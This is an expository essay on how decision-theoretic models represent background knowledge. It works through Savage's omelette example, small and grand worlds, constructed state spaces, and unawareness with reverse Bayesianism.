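# How decision-theoretic agent models represent background and situation

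## What a decision model takes as given

Decision theory studies how agents, such as people, families, firms and governments, choose and ought to choose when they are unsure what will result. Its central model describes an agent by five things: the acts open to it, the possible states of the world, the consequence of each act in each state, the probability of each state, and a number for how good each consequence is. The best act can be calculated from these five. But people who choose well also rely on background that isn't among the five, including the countless facts they take for granted, their sense of what matters in a situation, and their knowledge of how to do things. Whether a formal model can represent this background depends on which part of it one means.

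The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which first appeared in 1954, gave the model the form that most later writers use. A state, for him, is a description of the world complete in every respect that bears on the choice. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person (many later writers say "outcome"). An act is a function: it attaches one consequence to each state, so that two acts with the same consequences in every state count as the same act. The probability P(s) measures how confident the agent is that state s obtains, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. The utility u measures how much the agent values a consequence. If u(a, s) stands for the utility of what act a brings about in state s, the expected utility of a is

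EU(a) = P(s₁) · u(a, s₁) + P(s₂) · u(a, s₂) + … + P(sₙ) · u(a, sₙ)

and the rule is to choose an act with the highest total. "Expected" means only "averaged by probability". The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has the example of a wild mushroom that is probably delicious (probability 0.8, utility 1) but may be a death cap (probability 0.2, utility −100). Eating it has an expected utility of −19.2, which is not a result that anyone could actually get.

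### The omelette

In Savage's own example, a cook making an omelette already has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. The sixth egg may be rotten, and the cook must either use it now or waste it. Savage supplied the consequences; the utilities in brackets are illustrative.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette, five good eggs lost (0) |
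| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost (6) | five-egg omelette (8) |

Let p be the probability that the egg is good. Then:

- Bowl: 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p
- Saucer: 9p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 2p
- Throw away: 6p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 2p

The bowl and the saucer are equally good choices when 10p = 7 + 2p, or p = 0.875. A cook who is 90 per cent sure the egg is good should break it straight into the bowl (9 against 8.8). A cook who is only 80 per cent sure should use the saucer (8.6 against 8). The saucer is the best choice for p between 0.25 and 0.875. Below 0.25, it is better to throw the egg away unopened, because the cook would usually dirty a saucer only to find a rotten egg.

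Skipping the saucer gains 1 if the egg is good and loses 7 if it is rotten, so it is worth the risk only when the odds of a good egg are better than 7 to 1, a probability above 0.875. Doubling every utility or adding 50 to each would not change this threshold, because only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful, as Thoma explains in *Decision Theory*. The zero assigned to a ruined omelette is arbitrary, like the zero on the Celsius scale.

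### Three kinds of background

Only someone who already understood kitchens could have set up this calculation. It assumes that eggs are for eating, that a rotten egg ruins the good ones it is mixed with, that the stove works, that nobody at the table is allergic, and that the cook can crack an egg and recognise a rotten one in a saucer. It also assumes that nothing else in the kitchen, such as a pan smoking on the stove, matters more just now than the omelette. Savage remarks that a real egg "has many other features" besides being good or rotten, and he sets them aside. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, traces these givens to the agent's continuing projects and to its natural and social surroundings, which together supply the resources for acting, the information, often the standards for judging results, and the problem itself.

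The items on that list are not all left out of the table in the same way. That the stove works and that rotten eggs spoil omelettes are **background facts**, which the decision relies on but the model omits because the cook holds them fixed. The model can include such a fact by adding states. Savage imagines a cook who is unsure whether one bad egg will spoil a six-egg omelette, and he replaces the two states with four, one for each combination of whether the egg is good and whether a bad egg spoils the omelette. The original two-column table is the special case in which the probability of spoiling is 1. Suppose instead that the cook thinks spoiling is as likely as not, whatever the condition of the egg, and values an unspoiled omelette at 10. If p is the probability that the egg is good, the bowl is then worth 10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 5p, and it overtakes the saucer when p is about 0.67 instead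 of 0.875.

The stove and the allergy can be handled the same way, but each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of columns, so ten of them turn two states into 2,048. The method does not work for mathematical facts, because Savage's idealised agent makes no errors of logic and so, he notes, cannot be uncertain about any mathematical question that a proof or a calculation could settle. A real cook may be unsure of the hundredth digit of π, but no column in Savage's table can represent that doubt.

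The **problem description** is the choice of which acts, states and consequences to list, and how finely. Here the cook lists three acts, treats "rotten" as yes-or-no, and counts the washing-up but not the look of the finished dish. A different description can lead to different advice. Savage considers a cook who would fall back on toast, and replaces "break it into the bowl" with "break it into the bowl and, if that goes wrong, have toast". If toast rates a 3, the new act has an expected value of 3 + 7p and the threshold falls to 0.8.

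The formula can give the wrong answer when the problem is badly described. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes an exercise about a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and draws up a table with the columns "will pass" and "won't pass". In each column, not studying brings the same result as studying, plus some fun, so the table favors not studying whatever the probability of passing. The mistake is in the choice of columns, because studying affects whether the student passes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, which Thoma sets out beside Savage's, avoids this mistake by letting the probability of a state vary with the act. But someone still has to choose passing and fun as the things to list. Bradley says explicitly that the theory does not require anyone to frame a problem in a particular way and applies only once the problem has been framed.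 Savage called the simplified problem a small world and the fully detailed one a grand world, and thought that choosing the small world might be a matter of judgment and experience.

The model also takes as given the cook's ability to crack an egg. This is **know-how**, the practical ability to do something or cope with a situation, whether or not anyone could state it as facts. It enters the model through the list of acts. Bradley counts something as an option only if the agent is equally capable of doing it and of not doing it, so "break it into the bowl" belongs in the table only for someone who can break an egg. But in Savage's scheme an act only pairs states with consequences, so the table leaves out how the cook taps the egg on the rim and parts the shell.

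A clumsy cook could sensibly add a column to the decision table for the state in which bits of shell end up in the bowl, and give it a probability of 0.3. The column records how often the cook fails, but a novice who read that number would be no better at cracking eggs. Some philosophers go further and argue that no body of facts could amount to the skill, but the point about the column holds even if they are wrong.

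### A procedure, or a pattern in preferences

Hardly anyone calculates expected utilities before breaking an egg. Whether that counts against the theory depends on how one reads it. On the procedural reading, the agent maximises expected utility by listing the acts, states and consequences, assigning the numbers, multiplying, adding and choosing. On the as-if reading, the theory describes a pattern in the agent's preferences among acts. These preferences must be consistent in certain ways, so a cook must not, for instance, prefer the bowl to the saucer, the saucer to the bin, and the bin to the bowl. Savage proved that if preferences over a rich enough set of acts meet a short list of such conditions, then there are a probability function and a utility function for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The agent need not know of either function. Results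 like this are called representation theorems.

Savage and the economist Milton Friedman had already made the as-if claim in a 1948 paper, which Starmer (2004) quotes at length in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*: people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". The only test they accepted was whether the resulting predictions were accurate enough. In his book, Savage instead wanted conditions for checking that his own decisions were consistent, much as one uses logic to catch contradictions among one's beliefs. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* likewise presents expected utility as a way to assess what a decision procedure produces, not as the procedure itself.

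Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which probabilities and utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Someone who holds the mentalistic view can still deny that anybody calculates. The cook may really have a degree of confidence that the egg is good and a dislike of washing up, and the two may combine without any arithmetic.

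Several familiar objections apply only to decision theory as a procedure for deliberating. One is that the lists it requires would be too long to draw up. Savage agreed that people could not plan even a picnic or a game of chess by surveying every possible policy in advance. Another objection is that experienced people act without deliberating. An economist who uses the theory to predict insurance purchases can accept both objections and keep using it.

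The as-if reading also has problems, the first being that a few preferences reveal little about the agent. If the cook picks the saucer over the bowl, the utilities in the table imply a confidence below 0.875. But a cook who hardly minds washing up, and for whom using the saucer lowers utility by 0.2 instead of 1, would pick it at any confidence below 0.975. So we can't tell from the choice alone whether the cook is doubtful, or confident but hardly bothered by washing up. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, use the same example to make the general point that preferences over so small a table constrain the probabilities and utilities without determining them.

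To determine probabilities and utilities, Savage needs preferences over a vastly larger set of acts, some of them very odd. For every consequence there must be an act that yields it in every state, including one that yields a good six-egg omelette when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that the theory needs only two of these constant acts if it assigns utilities only to acts with finitely many possible consequences, which removes much of the oddity. They also think that the theorem runs opposite to the cook's reasoning. The cook forms a preference by considering how likely the egg is to be good and how annoying the saucer is, while the theorem derives probabilities and utilities from preferences.

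Even when the probability and utility functions are pinned down, they may not describe the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Steele and Stefánsson (2025) concede this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, though they regard a match as the best explanation of preferences that fit. In a second paper, of 1952, Friedman and Savage argued that people probably follow the consistency conditions, since people find them compelling on reflection. Starmer worries about the evidence for this inference, which also needs the premise that people rarely break principles they accept. One natural place to look for support is a tested theory of how minds choose, but the as-if approach had set out to do without one. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, objects to the normative use as well, because he thinks Savage's case for it relies on assumptions that experiments have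 refuted.

Both readings need a problem description. This is obvious for the procedure, but the as-if theorist needs one too, because whether preferences are consistent depends on how one describes the options. Take the cook whose preferences go in a circle from bowl to saucer to bin and back. Thoma shows that one can remove any such circle by treating, for example, "throwing the egg away when the alternative was the saucer" and "throwing the egg away when the alternative was the bowl" as different options. The philosopher John Broome, as Thoma reports, would count two consequences as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. That seems right, but it is a judgment about what matters, which the consistency conditions do not supply.

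The two readings differ over who must have the background. If the theory is a procedure, the agent must have it before starting. If the theory describes a pattern, an economist or philosopher can supply the background when describing the agent's behaviour, and the agent may act from habit. On either reading, one can ask whether the model itself represents a given piece of background, so that changing it would alter a state, a probability, a utility or the list of acts, and through these the choice. Two extra columns represented the doubt about spoiled omelettes in this way. Which of the three kinds of background can the formal models represent: background facts, the problem description, or know-how?

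## How a decision problem is cut out of a larger world

Savage tried to work out when an agent can trust a calculation made in a small world such as the omelette table. He began with a pair of proverbs, then compared the small world with the grand world mathematically.

### Two proverbs

In Savage's model, every choice is among complete plans, like that of the cook who decides in advance to have toast if the omelette is ruined. Savage sums up this approach with the proverb "look before you leap", and contrasts it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, looking before leaping would require a person to consider every possible state of the world and choose a single, fully detailed plan for the rest of their life. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do it.

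Savage saw some truth in both "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it," and he combined them in the idea of a small world. A person sets other problems aside and restricts attention to one small enough to think through completely before acting. The cook, for example, ignores next week's shopping and next year's holiday but considers every listed act in every listed state of the egg. Savage left the choice of a small world to judgment, but he observed that everyone has a lot of practice at it and that people mostly agree.

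### Small worlds inside the grand world

To say what makes a small world satisfactory, Savage imagines, "tongue in cheek", an agent whose only decision is how to live. This agent faces the grand world, and a small world groups the grand world's states into sets. "The sixth egg is good" is a single state in the omelette table, but in the grand world it is an enormous set of states that differ in the weather, the neighbours and everything else. The sets do not overlap and together they cover all the grand-world states, so they form a partition.

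Consequences are harder to deal with. Savage describes Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. On the simplest analysis Jones faces no uncertainty, because he is sure to get whichever he picks. But the convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and makes up for it only if Jones gets the long holiday in warm country he hopes for. He would prefer the cash if someone in his family fell ill, and either car if prices rose steeply. "Owning the convertible" therefore leads to different outcomes in different states of the grand world, so it is an act by Savage's definition. He concludes that small-world consequences are really grand-world acts, and that a consequence in the strict sense, with nothing left open, is an idealisation that perhaps nothing in life comes close to.

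The same is true of "no omelette, five good eggs lost", which the omelette table rated at 0. If the egg has a 0.8 chance of being good, the saucer beats the bowl by 8.6 to 8.0. Now suppose that there is a shop on the corner, that it is open with probability 0.9 whatever the condition of the egg, and that losing the eggs rates a 6 when the cook can go out and buy more. The "rotten" column then splits in two:

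| | Good (0.8) | Rotten, shop open (0.18) | Rotten, shop shut (0.02) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 10 | 6 | 0 | 9.08 |
| Saucer | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8.6 |

The bowl is now the better choice, even though the cook is just as confident about the egg as before and dislikes washing up just as much.

The cook could have reached the same result without the extra column by rating the loss of the eggs at 5.4, its average value with the shop taken into account (0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0). The smaller table was wrong only in rating that loss at 0. A small-world consequence has the right utility when that utility equals the expected utility of the grand-world act it stands for. Background knowledge can therefore enter the model through the utilities, without being listed as facts. A cook who has ruined many omelettes might have learned that it is usually no great disaster, and rate the loss at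 about 5.4 without thinking of the shop, which a cook without that experience would have to consider.

### When the probabilities agree

Savage calls a small world a **pseudo-microcosm** if it satisfies his postulates (the consistency conditions on preferences), and a **microcosm** if it also yields the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. The probabilities of a pseudo-microcosm may differ from the grand world's, but Savage proved, to his surprise, that the utilities always match.

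There are two ways of arriving at a small-world probability, as the philosopher Mareile Drechsler (2012) explains in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*. One can add up the probabilities of all the grand-world states that the small-world state contains, or one can work backwards from the agent's preferences among small-world acts. Write P(B) for the probability of an event B on the first method and Q(B) for its probability on the second. Take any two consequences, one better than the other, and let D be the difference in utility between them, which may vary from one grand-world state to another. Savage's result is then

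Q(B) = P(B) × (average of D when B obtains) ÷ (average of D overall)

The two probabilities are equal only if the better consequence is better by the same amount, on average, whether or not B obtains.

A refinement of the omelette example, which Drechsler takes from Shafer, shows how this can fail. The cook has a guest who can taste whether eggs are fresh, meaning less than 36 hours old. Suppose an omelette made from the five eggs in the bowl is better than toast by 20 if those eggs are fresh and by 10 if they are stale. Suppose also that all six eggs came from the same shop, and the sixth is good exactly when the other five are fresh. The sixth egg is still good with probability 0.8, so the five-egg omelette is better than toast by 18 on average (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10).

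Suppose the cook is offered two bets. The first gives the cook the omelette if the sixth egg is good and toast if it is not. Compared with certain toast, this bet is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. The second gives the omelette if any of eight winning tickets is drawn from a drum of nine, and toast otherwise. Since the draw is independent of the eggs, this bet is worth 8/9 × 18 = 16. The cook is therefore indifferent between the bets, and an observer would infer that the cook thinks the egg has an 8 in 9 chance of being good, or about 0.89, when the cook's actual confidence is 0.8.

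An observer who multiplies 0.89 by the average advantage of 18 still gets the correct value of 16. The error comes from mixing the two methods. If the cook multiplies an honest estimate of 0.8 by the average advantage of 18, the first bet seems to be worth 14.4, and the cook will choose the tickets even if someone adds a bonus of 1 to the bet. People risk this mistake when they fill in a decision table in the ordinary way, with an honest estimate of each probability and an overall estimate of how good each consequence is.

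Savage thought there was little danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real one. But he could not find a way to test his condition without taking the grand world "much too seriously", and he called this difficulty "ground for caution". He did feel sure about lotteries. The number drawn affects an ordinary person's life only through the prizes, so a car is worth the same to its winner whichever ticket won it. He admitted that he could not give a formal analysis of why such confidence is justified. Eggs are a harder case than lottery tickets, because a rotten egg is also evidence about the refrigerator, the shop and the other eggs.

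### The stage before the axioms

The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, thinks that an agent does most of the work of finding suitable probabilities for its decision table before Savage's axioms apply, in a process that nobody has modelled. Savage's theory requires only that an agent's judgements be consistent, and consistent judgements can still be badly wrong. Binmore's agent, Alice, starts with gut feelings. For each thing she might learn, she asks what she would believe after learning it. The answers usually clash, so she adjusts them, changing most readily those she feels least sure of, until they are consistent. Binmore calls this process "massaging".

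Suppose the cook feels that the egg has a 0.8 chance of being good. Old eggs float in water, so the cook would put the chance at 0.1 on seeing the egg float and at 0.9 on seeing it sink. The cook also guesses that floating and sinking are equally likely. These judgements are inconsistent, because the last three together imply that the chance of a good egg is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The cook could lower the 0.8 to 0.5, or keep it and reduce the chance of floating to one in eight. Either change would satisfy the laws of probability, so the cook has to choose between them using a memory of when the eggs were bought or a general sense of how long eggs keep.

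Once Alice has finished, all her judgements about what she would believe follow from a single **prior**, the set of probabilities she holds before observing anything. Updating this prior on new evidence by Bayes' rule then only reproduces judgements she has already made, and Binmore calls the rule a book-keeping tool. He argues that many economists have the order backwards because they start with a prior and treat updating as the whole of rational learning. He sees his own order, with judgements before the prior, in how Savage worked. When the economist Maurice Allais showed Savage that his answers to a set of choices violated his own axioms, Savage revised the answers.

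Massaging is possible only if Alice can go through everything she might learn, so Binmore confines the theory to small worlds. He cites Savage as calling it "preposterous" to use the theory anywhere else. *Making decisions in large worlds* makes the same claim, and defines a large world as one with some bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them. Savage's text is less clear-cut. He applies the word to the "look before you leap" principle "carried to extremes", and in the same sentence defends the principle as the right thing to study. He also writes that the single decision about how to live had guided the whole argument of his book. He seems to have accepted the grand world as an ideal while denying that anyone could plan in it.

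The case for an earlier stage does not depend on what Savage meant, however. The floating egg example shows that the axioms cannot replace that stage. A defender of the theory can reply that they were never supposed to, any more than logic is supposed to supply a person's premises. That seems a fair reply, but it concedes that the cook used background knowledge of eggs before the model existed, and that only the resulting numbers appear in the table. Binmore accepts using the theory in games, whose rules fix the possibilities, or in statistics when similar priors have worked well in similar cases.

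### Doing without the grand world

Shafer rejects the grand world as a standard. According to Drechsler, he called it "an outrageous fiction" and pointed out that nobody could verify that their small-world probabilities agree with it. Drechsler herself argues that any model has to leave something out, yet any feature might matter to some decision, so there is no principled point at which to stop adding features to a supposedly complete model.

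Shafer holds that people construct small worlds rather than finding them ready-made inside a larger one. He sees expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a person's decision problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be good or bad, and sometimes a different kind of argument is more convincing. A cook who gives the egg a 0.8 probability of being good is treating it like a ticket from a drum in which 80 of the 100 tickets are marked "good". The quality of this comparison depends particularly on whether anything else the cook values depends on the egg's condition. Savage's condition for a microcosm requires much the same thing, but Savage asked for a match with a complete model, whereas Shafer asks for a judgement about the particular case.

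Savage and Shafer also disagree about what to do when two small worlds lead to different choices. Savage imagines a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to have a radio installed, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling next to the price of the car. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it. Savage says the man has discovered an error in his first preference. According to Drechsler, Shafer replies that it is up to the man which description suits him better, and that he may be best able to tell what a radio is worth to him while he is buying the car.

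Shafer is right that consistency alone does not favour the second description, since the man could equally well resolve the conflict by deciding that a radio is worth $93.85. But that does not make the two descriptions equally good. If the radio looks cheap only because the man has just been thinking in thousands of dollars, he has a reason to distrust the first description, because he will pay for the radio out of the same money as his groceries. To recognise that reason, he needs some understanding of how people misjudge prices, which neither small world contains.

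In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce keeps the grand world but requires instead that the agent make the same choice in the small world as in the grand world. This is easier to satisfy than Savage's condition. In the example of the fresh eggs, the small world is not a microcosm because it gives a probability of 0.89 where the cook's real confidence is 0.8, yet the observer who uses 0.89 with the matching utilities still ranks the bets correctly. That is enough for someone who only wants to know what to do, but not for someone who wants the probability itself, say to tell a neighbour how likely her own eggs are to be rotten.

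### Refining only where it matters

Joyce's condition suggests a natural defence of small worlds. Every model simplifies, and this does no harm unless more detail would change the choice, so an agent can start with a small table and refine it only where that would make a difference. To do this, the agent has to know where more detail would matter, and Binmore's comparison with geometry helps to show the difficulty. Greek geometers who measured triangles locally would have found that the angles added up to very nearly 180 degrees, although the angles of a large enough triangle on the round earth add up to more. A surveyor can safely treat a field as flat and knows how big a field can get before the curvature matters, because the geometry of the sphere gives the size of the error. An agent with a small world has no grand-world calculation to compare it with.

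The agent can sometimes do without one. In the original table the saucer leads by 0.6. Because the loss of the five eggs occurs with probability 0.2, a fact that affects only that loss can overturn the lead only if it raises the loss's average value above 3. So instead of listing the shop, the obliging neighbour and the leftover pizza, the cook can ask whether ruining the whole bowl could be as good as a 3. A cook with a reasonable sense of how mornings go can often answer that. This is the best version of the defence, and it works when the lead is wide and the agent's rough sense of the values is sound. But that rough sense is itself background that the table does not contain.

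A refinement that changes the choice doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the one the cook would make in the grand world. Suppose that the cook, having thought of the shop, also remembers that there is a 0.6 probability that the guest will have to leave before anyone could get back from it, in which case the shop is no help. The average value of losing the eggs drops from 5.4 to 2.16 (0.9 × 0.4 × 6), the value of using the bowl drops to about 8.43, and the saucer, at 8.6, is the best choice again. The cook would therefore use the saucer after considering neither fact or both, but the bowl after considering only the shop.

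Looking also takes time, and Savage recommended it only where it is not too slow or expensive. The theory can be used to calculate what some kinds of looking are worth. Once the shop is in the table, and leaving aside the guest's departure, the cook can work out the value of ringing up to ask whether it is open. If it is, the cook uses the bowl, for 9.2; if it isn't, the saucer, for 8.6. The expected value is 9.14 with the call and 9.08 without it, so the call is worth 0.06. Thinking of the shop was worth 0.48, eight times as much, because it moved the cook from an option worth 8.6 to one worth 9.08. But the cook could not have calculated this beforehand, since the calculation needs the shop to be in the table already.

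An agent can have a record beforehand of how often further thought has changed similar decisions. A cook who has made breakfast for years may have good grounds for thinking no further about an egg. Binmore accepts the same kind of support for a statistician's prior. It depends on the new case being similar to the old ones, which the rules guarantee in a card game. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) defines a large world as one in which the agent does not know or anticipate every aspect of the situation that might be relevant. In such a world, a good record may be no guide. Binmore remarks that nobody would argue that Isaac Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up. Newton could not have learned from his experience of slower bodies that his model needed refining at those speeds.

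## How the list of possibilities is built and revised

Savage's cook starts with a finished table, and Savage left the choice of that table to judgment. Later writers have tried to make some of that judgment part of the theory. Some derive the states from something an agent is more likely to have already, such as a list of acts or a vocabulary. Others ask how an agent should revise its probabilities, or its list of acts, when it thinks of something new.

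### States built from acts and consequences

Savage takes states and consequences as given and defines an act as a way of pairing them. The economist Edi Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, takes acts and consequences as given and constructs the states. A state, on his definition, assigns one consequence to each act, so anyone who knew the true state would know what every act would lead to. With m acts and n consequences there are nᵐ such assignments. If the cook can use the bowl, the saucer or the bin, and breakfast will be either a success (S) or a failure (F), there are 2³ = 8 states:

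| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | S | S | S | S | F | F | F | F |
| Saucer | S | S | F | F | S | S | F | F |
| Bin | S | F | S | F | S | F | S | F |

An agent will usually think that some of these assignments are impossible. Karni therefore lists the consequences that each act could have. In his version of the omelette problem, using the bowl leads to a six-egg omelette or none. Using the saucer leads to a six-egg or a five-egg omelette, with washing-up either way, and throwing the egg away leads only to a five-egg omelette. Five consequences and three acts give 125 assignments, but only 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of them are possible. Two of the four are Savage's states, good and rotten. In the other two, the egg would have ruined the omelette but looked fine in the saucer, or the reverse. Savage omits these states because he assumes that the cook never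 misjudges an egg. Karni includes them and lets the cook decide whether to give them any probability, so the model now represents the possibility of misjudging an egg.

Karni's construction also leaves out some distinctions. Savage distinguished throwing away a good egg from throwing away a rotten one, but Karni merges the two, because a cook who throws away an unopened egg never finds out which it was. In the earlier table, throwing the egg away became a worse choice as the egg became more likely to be good. In Karni's version it has a single utility, which cannot reflect a cook's dislike of wasting good eggs. Karni also treats two background conditions as the same state if every act has the same consequence in both, and he calls the difference between them immaterial to choice. Whether an egg is rotten because the refrigerator failed or because the shop sold it old makes no difference to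 the omelette, but it matters when the cook later decides whether to use the milk, which a failed refrigerator may also have spoiled. A state space built from all the cook's acts at once, which Karni also allows, would preserve the difference, but it would be about as hard to write down as Savage's grand world.

In Karni's approach, the list of states grows when the agent discovers a new consequence or act. Two acts and two consequences give four states. In **expansion**, the agent discovers a third consequence, which adds five new states to the four old ones, for a total of 3² = 9. In **refinement**, the agent instead discovers a third act, which splits each old state in two according to which consequence the new act would have, for a total of 2³ = 8.

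Writing out the states in this way also shows that some of the odd acts Savage's theorem requires are incoherent. In *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, Schipper (2016) describes an agent who can own a firm or not and will end up with $100 or nothing. There are four states and 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign a consequence to each state. One of these assignments yields $100 in every state, including the state in which owning and not owning both yield nothing, so it contradicts that state's description. By Schipper's count, only 4 of the 16 are coherent. A theorist can discard the other 12, but the remaining choices provide much less information about the agent's beliefs. The same problem exists when the states are bare labels like s₁ and s₂, but it is harder to notice.

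Schipper also shows that an observer who assumes too short a list of possibilities can misjudge an agent. In a well-known experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a $100 bet on red to the same bet on green, yet prefer a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". This violates Savage's conditions if red, green and blue are the only states. But suppose a participant thinks the urn holds 30 balls of each colour and one stray brown ball, and that the experimenter would pay out on brown only for the bets on red and on "green or blue". The bet on red is then worth about $34 and the bet on green $33, while "green or blue" is worth $67 and "red or blue" $66, so the preferences are consistent. It may be far-fetched that many participants think this way, but an observer cannot rule it out from their choices alone.

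### Choices as small programs

Karni's agent still needs a list of consequences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) starts with a few simple choices and tests instead of consequences and states. A simple choice might be "use the bowl", and a test is a yes-or-no question about the world, such as "does the egg float?" The agent can build new tests using "and" and "not". If t is a test and a and b are choices, then "if t then a else b" is also a choice. For example, "if the egg floats, throw it away; otherwise use the bowl" is a small program, and programs can contain other programs.

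The agent has preferences among these programs, and the main condition on those preferences is an axiom called cancellation. Suppose one pair of programs is "use the bowl" and "use the saucer", and a second pair is "use the bowl if the egg floats, otherwise the saucer" and "use the saucer if the egg floats, otherwise the bowl". Whether or not the egg floats, each pair results in one use of the bowl and one of the saucer. A cook who prefers "use the bowl" to the first program of the second pair must therefore not also prefer "use the saucer" to the second program of that pair. The same restriction applies to longer collections of programs that match in this way under every possible set of answers to the tests. The axiom also rules out circular preferences.

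Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences satisfy a version of this axiom if and only if they can be represented as maximising expected utility for some set of states, set of consequences, probabilities and utilities. Savage's theorem derives only the probabilities and utilities. If the agent can compare every pair of programs, one probability function and one utility function are enough, and each complete set of answers to the tests can serve as a state, so n tests give at most 2ⁿ states. If the agent cannot compare some programs, the representation may need several such functions, and extra states for the different ways the agent might make up its mind.

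However, the representation is far from unique. As with the small omelette table, a few preferences leave the probabilities open. If an agent prefers a to b, and would rather have a when t is true and b when t is false than the other way round, any probability for t above one half will fit. The consequences are also partly an artefact of the proof, which first lets the value of a simple choice vary from state to state and then redefines the consequences to remove the variation. Blume and colleagues accept that it makes sense to talk of beliefs and desires here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of consequences. The theorem therefore provides a description of the problem that fits the agent's preferences but need not be the one the agent has in mind.

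The approach is more informative about how wording affects choices. Blume and colleagues apply it to a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group saw how many of 100 patients would be alive at three points in time, and another saw how many would be dead:

| | After treatment | After one year | After five years |
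|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 alive / 10 dead | 68 alive / 32 dead | 34 alive / 66 dead |
| Radiation | 100 alive / 0 dead | 77 alive / 23 dead | 22 alive / 78 dead |

Only 18 per cent of those shown the survival figures preferred radiation, against 44 per cent of those shown the mortality figures. Savage's model cannot explain this difference, because the two descriptions pick out the same states. In the constructive model, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate tests, and the logic does not connect them. Any connection has to come from what Blume and colleagues call the agent's theory, a set of statements that the agent takes to be true in every state. The agent must respond to both descriptions in the same way if its theory includes the statement that 90 alive means 10 dead, but may respond differently otherwise.

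This makes background facts an explicit part of the model and shows how many of them an agent needs. The cancer example has a separate test for each possible number of living patients from 0 to 100, and for each possible number of dead patients, at three points in time. Adding one test for each of the two treatments brings the total to 608 tests. The theory must even include the fact that exactly 90 and exactly 68 patients cannot both be alive at the same moment.

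The model seems incomplete as an explanation of the experiment, though. It allows the two groups to differ but does not predict which treatment gains from which wording. Nearly all the participants would presumably have agreed, if asked, that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, but they may not have used this fact. A theory that either contains a statement or lacks it has no obvious way to describe such people.

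Tests can also represent doubt about a digit of π, which Savage's table could not. "The hundredth digit is even" can be a test, and an agent whose theory lacks the necessary arithmetic can be unsure of the answer. Blume and colleagues go on to drop the requirement that agents recognise every logical truth.

The language in which the agent states its tests remains fixed, as does the list of simple choices. Different agents may have different languages. In an example from Blume and colleagues, an investor who judges a company by its earnings can trade shares with one who uses astrology, though neither understands the other's reasons. But an agent can't acquire a new test, and Blume and colleagues leave that for later work. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, extend the approach to acts that are themselves descriptions, such as "make the minimum wage $15". The description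 leaves open what else would change, and they show how an agent's preferences can reveal what it expects, such as whether businesses would close. The agent still has to start with words for businesses and wages.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A cook who has never heard of salmonella does not give it a low probability. The cook gives it no probability at all. This is **unawareness**, and in 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that a standard state space cannot represent it. They asked for three things that seem true of unawareness:

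- Someone who is unaware of a thing does not know it, and does not know that they do not know it.
- Nobody knows, of a particular thing, that they are unaware of it.
- Someone who is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the cook is unaware of salmonella. By the third condition, the cook is also unaware of this unawareness. By the first, the cook does not know that they do not know of this unawareness. But by the second, the cook does not know of this unawareness in any state, and in a standard model an agent knows whatever holds in every state. So the cook does know that they do not know of it, which is a contradiction. In a standard model that meets these conditions, nobody is ever unaware of anything.

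One remedy is to use several state spaces, some richer than others, and let the agent reason in a poorer one than the modeller's. Schipper points out that Karni's construction provides such a family, because each choice of acts and consequences produces a state space, and adding acts or consequences produces a richer one. The agent's unawareness then depends on which space it reasons in. This doesn't settle what the agent's probabilities should be after it moves to a richer space.

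Bayes' rule doesn't tell an agent how to add a new possibility, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent already has. In 2013 Karni and the economist Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called **reverse Bayesianism**: when an agent becomes aware of something new, the ratios between its old probabilities should stay the same. Suppose the cook gives 0.8 to the egg's being good and 0.2 to its being rotten, and then realises that a housemate may have hard-boiled it. If the cook gives this new possibility 0.1, the remaining 0.9 is divided between the old ones in the same proportion as before, so they get 0.72 and 0.18. The rule is called "reverse" because Bayes' rule would undo the change, restoring 0.8 and 0.2 if the cook later ruled out the hard-boiled egg.

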